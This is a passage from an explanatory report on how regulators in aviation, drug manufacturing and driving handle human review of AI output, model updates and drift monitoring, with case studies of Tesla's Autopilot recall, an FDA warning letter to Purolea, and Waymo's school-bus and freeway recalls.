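Such a benchmark would also need correct answers, and for some features experts may not be able to provide them. Brunt and colleagues, who worked on an atlas of ballooned cells for training AI tools, reported in 2022 that specialists agreed on ballooning with a kappa of only 0.197. A benchmark built on their scores would depend heavily on which specialists the organisers chose. Patients' later health would be a better standard, but fibrosis usually takes years to progress to cirrhosis.

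## When a person is relied on to check the AI

All three industries accept less evidence about a model if a person checks its output. Collins could develop its cruise-level network at DAL D because a pilot can ignore a poor suggestion. PathAI's tool scores biopsies for drug trials on the condition that a pathologist accepts or rejects each score. In cars, a driver-assistance system is allowed to miss some hazards because the driver is supposed to be watching the road. Safety then depends partly on how well the person checks.

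### The reviewer in draft Annex 22

Clause 3.3 of the draft European rules on AI in medicine factories applies when a factory has tested a model less because a person makes the decision using the model's output. The description of the model's intended use should then state the person's responsibilities. The factory should also monitor the person's training and consistency "like any other manual process", in the words of the PIC/S text.

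Under Clause 10.5, the factory should also keep records of the reviews. If the process is critical or the factory has tested the model only lightly, the reviewer may have to check every output under a written procedure. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, calls this arrangement a trade and thinks the human half is harder, because most teams have far more practice testing software than showing that someone reviews consistently. Clause 3.3 sets no minimum for the share of errors a reviewer must catch.

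### The driver under UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems, which steer and control the speed while the driver supervises. In many places, the original text (*UN Regulation No 171*, 2024) requires only that the system "aim to" do something, such as avoid a collision when it detects the risk of one. The system might not always follow each country's traffic rules, and the driver's involvement is "deemed to compensate" for this.

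In return, the car has to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver looks away and ignores every warning, the car must respond no later than the times in the table.

| Seconds after the driver looks away | Response | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A visual warning, normally with a sound or vibration | 139 m |
| 8 | A more intense warning | 222 m |
| 13 | An instruction to take control immediately | 361 m |
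| 18 | The car starts bringing itself to a safe stop | 500 m |

If the car has to begin such a stop more than once, the system must stay off until the driver next starts the car. A driver who takes both hands off the wheel should get a warning within 5 seconds, or within 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is still watching the road. An April 2026 proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let cars omit these warnings on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h.

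In the introduction to the regulation, UNECE acknowledges two weaknesses. The better a system works, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it. The monitoring also detects only physical signs of inattention, not whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about the road.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose a model makes an error in 2 per cent of cases and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the errors. Only 0.2 per cent of cases then end in an uncaught error. By the zero-failure formula, a factory would need 1,497 cases without an error to show that the model achieves an error rate of 0.2 per cent by itself, but only 149 to show that it achieves 2 per cent. The reviewer therefore seems to reduce the testing needed by nine-tenths.

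But the factory also has to show that the reviewer catches 90 per cent of errors, which requires the reviewer to catch 29 errors out of 29. If 2 per cent of cases contain an error, as in real work, the reviewer must check about 1,450 cases to see 29 errors, which removes most of the saving. The factory could shorten the test by putting errors in half the cases, but the result would apply to real work only if people catch rare errors as reliably as common ones.

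| Model's error rate | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Cases with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 0.25% |

If the catch rate falls to 50 per cent, five times as many errors get through. In the last row, the improved model makes a quarter as many errors, but if the reviewer relaxes and catches only half of them, slightly more errors get through than before.

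### Experiments on rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked 12 volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

Experts show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

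Better models still reduce uncaught errors. With the tool-search figures, a model that errs in 10 per cent of cases would leave uncaught errors in 1.6 per cent, and one that errs in 1 per cent would leave them in 0.3 per cent. Cutting the model's errors tenfold therefore cuts uncaught errors about fivefold. The danger is testing reviewers under easy conditions, when errors are common. A factory that measured its reviewers with errors in half the cases would expect them to miss 7 per cent of errors. For the model that errs in 1 per cent of cases, it would predict uncaught errors in 0.07 per cent instead of 0.3.

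People who trust a machine may catch fewer of its errors, even when errors are fairly common. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers caught 33 per cent of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and 82 per cent when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of these faults.

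Professional pilots also miss such failures. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator where the automation made mistakes, such as loading the wrong altitude. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of these mistakes, although their instruments showed the correct information.

A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may adopt it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced did so 80 per cent and 20 per cent of the time. A factory that measures how well its inspectors work unaided and assumes they will catch a model's errors equally well could be badly wrong.

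### Experiments with drivers

Drivers' attention tends to decline as they get used to a system. In a study by the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent 20 volunteers a car each for a month. Ten of the cars could steer within the lane as well as control their speed. After a month, their drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using the steering function. They were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, and the study did not measure crashes.

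Drivers can also fail to intervene while looking at the road. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. At the end, the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, which the automation did not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told many of them about the system's limits. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers in this situation (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to act. The kind of driver monitor that Regulation 171 requires would not have detected a problem.

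Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has studied such systems, told Fortune (2024) that drivers can keep their eyes on the road and still be "a million miles away in your head".

### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that steers the car within its lane and adjusts its speed to traffic. On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 American cars with Autopilot because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. The recall followed an investigation that began in 2021.

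NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reviewed 956 Tesla crashes and set aside 489, for example because the data were insufficient or the other driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. At least 13 fatal crashes apparently involved foreseeable misuse.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those 59 for ten or more. A car at 70 miles an hour covers 156 metres in five seconds, but needs only about 117 metres to stop if the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². In 82 per cent of 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked in the last second or not at all.

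The drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks. NHTSA concluded that the checks were weak for a system that did so much of the driving. Unlike the rival systems NHTSA tested, Autopilot resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering and then switched its own steering off, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

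These figures come only from crashes, so they cannot show how often drivers caught Autopilot's mistakes. The agency also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which devices such as airbags deployed. Airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police.

Tesla's remedy was a software update with larger warnings on some models, stricter monitoring in some situations, and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars. In tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency's test centre found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began.

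Another part of the remedy let drivers start Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would also switch off the cruise control, and the car would slow noticeably. But the setting was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving.

A count of twenty crashes, without mileage figures, doesn't show whether the crash rate fell. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, nearly 99 per cent, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That percentage doesn't measure how many drivers now pay attention.

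### Purolea's unreviewed documents

Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan drug maker that produces homeopathic products, relied on AI agents for its specifications, procedures and production records. In its warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA faulted the firm for failing to review these documents. If Purolea resumes production, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear any AI output the firm uses for manufacturing compliance.

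The firm's use of AI was only one of many problems. Its quality unit had also failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before the products went on sale. The firm had not tested finished batches for microbes, and inspectors found insects and filth in the building. A lawyer interviewed for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter does not mean that the FDA opposes AI.

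A reviewer needs a source independent of the AI, such as a checklist drawn from the regulations, to notice what the AI has left out. Someone can find a wrong temperature in a procedure by comparing it with the approved value, but a missing procedure leaves nothing to compare. Purolea's AI agent never mentioned that process validation was required, so a reviewer who had learned the rules from the agent would have missed the omission too. The FDA's instruction to review every output does not include a test of how well the reviewer does it, whereas draft Annex 22 at least calls for monitoring.

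### Errors that no single output reveals

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer can miss an error when each case looks reasonable on its own. This is how reviewers missed the problem with the tool described earlier, which rated every deviation at a packaging site as medium or low risk.

Suppose 10 per cent of deviations at such a site should be rated high. A single medium rating is no cause for suspicion, because 90 per cent of deviations should be rated medium or low. But a correct tool would have only about a 5 per cent chance of rating 29 deviations in a row medium or low. A chart of ratings by site could reveal the problem after about 30 deviations. If those 30 went to five different reviewers, all five might miss the problem.

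After finding the error, the company in Bhandari's account now requires a formal change and an assessment to use the tool at a site it was not trained on. Comparing the results by site, product or month takes little effort, and someone other than the reviewers can do it.

### Measures that help reviewers

Telling people to be careful has limited value, since the drivers on the test track crashed despite explicit instructions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that under the EU AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are still expected to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

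Planting known errors works better, at least in the laboratory. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. But people missed fewer after short practice sessions interrupted their search. In these sessions, targets were common and people learned immediately whether they were right. The practice made them more willing to report a target, so a factory that copies the method should expect more false alarms. AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, lists "forced error" among the oversight measures in its guideline.

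Planted errors also provide the measurement that Clause 3.3 calls for. If a factory adds one wrong output each working day and its reviewers catch 225 of 250 in a year, their catch rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 86 to 93 per cent. The factory must remove any planted error the reviewers miss before it affects a product. It also needs a plan in case the catch rate is low. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests having a manual process as a fallback.

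Another option is to have people decide before they see the model's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 participants, who chose ingredients to make meals healthier. With these designs, participants followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often than when they saw its answer and an explanation straight away, but they rated the designs less favourably. A pathologist could work this way, although it would take more time, but a driver could not.

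Handing the task back to people from time to time can also help. In another flight simulation, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had some volunteers take over the engine gauges from the automation for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. After the automation resumed, these volunteers caught more of its failures than those who had never taken over.

A backup that works even when the driver isn't paying attention may do more than further warnings. Regulation 171 requires every car with driver assistance to have automatic emergency braking as well. In ordinary human-driven cars, Cicchino (2017) of the IIHS found that forward-collision warning combined with automatic braking halved the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle ahead. The benefit could be smaller in cars with driver assistance, because the two systems may share a camera and miss the same obstacle. Drivers also need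 to know when the car cannot see well. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) expanded an investigation into how Tesla's cars detect poor visibility and alert the driver, and planned to analyse six recent incidents that might be related.

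## Updates and monitoring after approval

The evidence behind an approval covers one version of a product. The EMA, for example, accepted only the locked version of PathAI's biopsy tool. If PathAI retrained it, the weights would change and the old test results might no longer apply.

Ordinary code has the same problem, but engineers can usually contain it. If a programmer changes the wheels-up horn to sound below 700 feet instead of 800, the team can follow the links between requirements and code to find what else depends on that number, then repeat only the affected tests. The team can't narrow down the tests this way for a trained network, because it has no such links.

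Even in a model as simple as a straight line fitted to data, adding one training example can change the output for almost every input. Suppose a developer fits a line to three examples, in which inputs of 0, 1 and 2 have outputs of 0, 1 and 2. The line fits them perfectly. The developer then learns that an input of 4 should give 0, adds that example and refits the line. The new line gives about 0.8 for an input of 0 and 0.7 for an input of 2, both of which were right before. It also gives about 0.7 for an input of 4, so the retraining hasn't fixed the fault. In a hand-written program, a programmer would have added the rule "if the input is 4, output 0" without changing any other output.

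Large networks are more flexible than a line, so a new example usually changes the old answers less, but some change is normal. Yan, Xiong and colleagues measured this in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). When they replaced an image network with a larger one, the error rate on ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs fell from about 30 to about 25 per cent. Yet the new network misclassified roughly 2,000 photographs that the old one had got right. Training the new network to match the old one's correct answers reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

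New errors also matter to the people who check a model, because they learn from experience when to trust it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed that an update can make a model more accurate but worsen the performance of the people working with it, if the new errors occur in cases the old version handled reliably.

### Which changes need fresh approval

Aircraft makers begin with a change impact analysis, in which engineers determine what a change could affect and which reviews and tests to repeat. Under American rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and a maker can approve minor changes itself under a procedure agreed with the FAA. Every other change is major and needs the FAA's approval. A retrained network that advises pilots would be hard to classify as minor, because nobody can identify the situations in which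 its advice stayed the same.

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that under EASA's guidance, a change to the development environment or to the computer that runs the model also requires an impact analysis, and that the earlier certification does not automatically carry over. The FAA sees frequent retraining as both an opportunity and a difficulty. Data from aircraft in service can reveal a fault quickly, but the maker can release corrections only as fast as it can assure each new version.

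For cars in countries that use type approval, UN Regulation 156 has governed software updates since 2021. An authority first audits the carmaker's update procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the carmaker then has to

1. identify which vehicles should receive it and confirm that it will work with their other software and hardware;
2. assess whether it affects any type-approved system, such as the steering, or adds a function that the car lacked at approval;
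3. if it affects an approval, notify the authority, which can accept the maker's documents or demand new tests;
4. install it safely, so that a failed update leaves the car with its previous software or in a safe state, and tell the owner what has changed.

Software relevant to an approval can carry an identification number, which lets an inspector check what a particular car is running. But the carmaker is the first to judge whether an update affects an approval, and Regulation 156 does not specify how to test a retrained model. A car could still pass the prescribed braking tests even if retraining had made its detector worse at recognising wheelchair users.

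The current European rule on changes in medicine factories is a single sentence, quoted in *Change Control for Computerised Systems*, which says the factory must make them "in a controlled manner in accordance with a defined procedure". Clause 10.1 of draft Annex 22 would also require the factory to evaluate whether to retest a model after changes to the model, the system around it, the process or the physical objects the model examines. The factory would have to fully justify any decision not to retest. A new supplier of glass vials would therefore count as a change for an inspection camera, even if the software stayed the same. Clause 10.2 requires measures to detect unauthorised changes. A factory could, for instance, compare a digital fingerprint of the stored weights with that of the tested version.

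Under the FDA's January 2025 draft on AI and drugs, the company should do a similar evaluation within the factory's quality system. It may have to repeat some of the seven steps, including retraining and retesting the model. It must also report a change that affects the model's performance, and how it does so can depend on the change's effect on the model and the drug's quality.

| Product | Changes that need fresh approval | Changes the company can make itself |
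|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Major changes | Minor changes, under an agreed procedure |
| Cars under type approval | Updates that affect an approved system, unless the authority accepts them without new tests | Other updates, with records |
| Cars in the United States | None under federal rules, unless the car has an exemption | All updates, though the car must still meet the standards and a safety defect triggers a recall |
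| Drug manufacture in the United States | Changes with substantial potential to harm the drug's quality | Lesser changes, with notice to the FDA or an entry in an annual report |
| Medical devices in the United States | Changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Lesser changes, and those in an approved change plan |

### Frozen models and pre-agreed change plans

A model that keeps learning in use has no fixed version to approve. If a hundred vial cameras each learned from their own operators' corrections, the factories would soon have a hundred different models. Some might get worse if, for example, an operator regularly overlooked faint particles and so taught the camera to accept them. The FAA notes that nobody could qualify each version of such a system, so the evidence would have to cover the learning itself. It suggests that this might take new regulations or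 recurrent certification. Draft Annex 22 excludes these models from critical uses, but the FDA's drug draft accepts that some models may be "self-evolving" and expects companies to identify and evaluate the resulting changes.

However, a frozen model cannot adapt when its surroundings change, and any known weakness remains while the company prepares a new application. If a better detector would prevent two injuries a month and approval takes six months, the delay leads to twelve preventable injuries.

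Since December 2022, US law has allowed makers of medical devices to submit a predetermined change control plan. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the effects it foresees. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the company can later make those changes without a new application. A plan for a medical device with a camera might allow the company to retrain the software on images from new hospitals, but not to add a new diagnosis. Under a comparable rule in the EU AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider set them out in advance.

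Drug companies can already do something similar for manufacturing. The FDA's draft points them to ICH Q12, an international guideline that lets a company propose which features of a process, including features of a model, it must not change without telling the regulator. The company can also agree with the regulator in advance on how it will handle changes to those features.

One objection to change plans is that quality can decline gradually. If a plan lets the share of defects missed rise by up to 0.2 percentage points with each update, five updates could raise it from 1 to 2 per cent, even though every version passed. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) simulated approval policies of this kind for medical software and found that this regularly happened under simple policies that did not control the overall error rate. Stricter policies prevented most bad approvals and still let useful updates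 through. Comparing every version with the one the regulator originally approved also helps.

The testing can also be expensive, because earlier test results no longer count once a model is retrained. If each test of a vial-inspection camera needs 2,365 new defective vials, a factory that retrained it monthly would need more than 28,000 a year. A regulator who approves a plan also has to trust the company to recognise results that the plan does not cover. Plans therefore seem best suited to narrow, repeated changes with a clear test, and much less suited to a driving system whose updates can affect any manoeuvre.

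### A camera whose lamp fades

A model whose weights are frozen can still get worse because its inputs change, which is called drift. Clause 10.3 of draft Annex 22 requires factories to monitor the model's performance, and mentions deteriorating lighting as a reason. Clause 10.4 requires them to use defined measures of drift to monitor whether the inputs still resemble those the model was meant for.

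In the vial camera's acceptance test, the average brightness of an image was 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 10 between images. Every hour, day and night, the system averages the brightness of 100 images. If the images are independent, chance alone gives these hourly averages a standard deviation of 10/√100 = 1. The factory has to decide how much an hourly average may differ from 120 before an alarm sounds. The last column assumes that the lamp has faded enough to lower the true average to 118.

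| Alarm limit | False alarms with a healthy lamp | Average time to notice the faded lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units from 120 | About one a day | 2 hours |
| 3 units | One every 15 days | 6 hours |
| 4 units | One every 22 months | 44 hours |

Staff who get an alarm every day may start to ignore it, so false alarms should be rare. A limit of 3 would keep them rare if images were independent, but real images are not. If brightness also varies between batches with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because the glass differs slightly, the hourly averages have a standard deviation of about 2.2. About 18 per cent of checks, or roughly four a day, would then cross the limit with nothing wrong. Tracking more measures also adds false alarms. With twenty independent measures, each with the same 1-in-370 chance of a false alarm per check, the factory would get more than one a day. Limits based on several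 months of normal production are safer than limits from a formula.

An alarm shows only that the inputs have changed. The model may work just as well on slightly darker images, or it may fail on images whose average brightness is unchanged, for instance if a replacement lamp produces glare on one side and shadow on the other. The factory can measure performance by planting known defective vials, but this is slow. Suppose it plants ten a day and the fading lamp raises the model's miss rate from 0.5 to 2 per cent. The first miss would take five days on average, and even with a working lamp the model would miss one every twenty days on average. Factories need both kinds of monitoring, because drift measures give earlier warning and planted defects show whether the model is missing more defects.

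### Reports from vehicles in use

The UN rules of June 2026 make monitoring a condition of approving driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must track how their vehicles perform after sale and report certain events to the authorities. Draft guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes report templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences". An event can undermine the safety case on which the approval depends. SAE International proposed wording that would treat a performance fault as an unreasonable risk only if its combined frequency and severity justify that conclusion.

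Much of this is unfinished. In May 2026 the UN working group listed system updates, thresholds and the practicalities of in-service reporting among its topics for future work. The choice of threshold could matter a great deal. Carmakers and their suppliers noted that the rules base some thresholds on crash recorder triggers, and a car that breaks the law without hitting anything would not set off a collision trigger.

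The United States has the same gap, because companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not near misses or traffic offences. NHTSA investigated Waymo after its cars began passing stopped school buses, and the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as what prompted the investigation.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, since children may be crossing. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature caused no known trouble with stopped school buses until Waymo changed a different part of the software, which predicted what other road users would do. The change was released on 20 August 2025 and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The new predictions sometimes caused the system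 to treat a waiting Waymo car as blocking the bus, and the car then drove past the extended stop arm to clear the path.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then continued. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo began installing a correction on 5 November, outside its normal release schedule, and finished on 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

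The Austin school district recorded many of the violations. In one, a car passed a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district said Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended", Government Technology reported.

Another violation happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the software correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus, the first vehicle to do so. The system then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus. The correction could not have prevented this error, because the remote worker made it.

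In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

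NHTSA has not concluded that the correction failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, so even a much lower rate of violations over the following year could produce more incidents in total. But the violations continued, so correcting the one fault Waymo had identified was not enough to stop them.

### Closed freeway lanes

A second Waymo recall had a clearer outcome. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways around Phoenix and San Francisco. The Washington Times (2026) reported that seven did so on 18 May alone, by driving between the cones that closed a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

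The recall in June covered 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The problem then came back, and Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. A new recall in November covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

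At the end of November, Waymo still had no final correction and was keeping its cars off freeways as an interim remedy. That spring, it had handled flooded roads in much the same way, restricting driving in bad weather and updating its maps (NHTSA, 2026) while it worked on the software. Narrowing the operational design domain is often the quickest response to a fault in a learned component because it requires no retraining. The cars can return to the excluded conditions once there is evidence that a new version handles them, but in June Waymo's evidence was not good enough.
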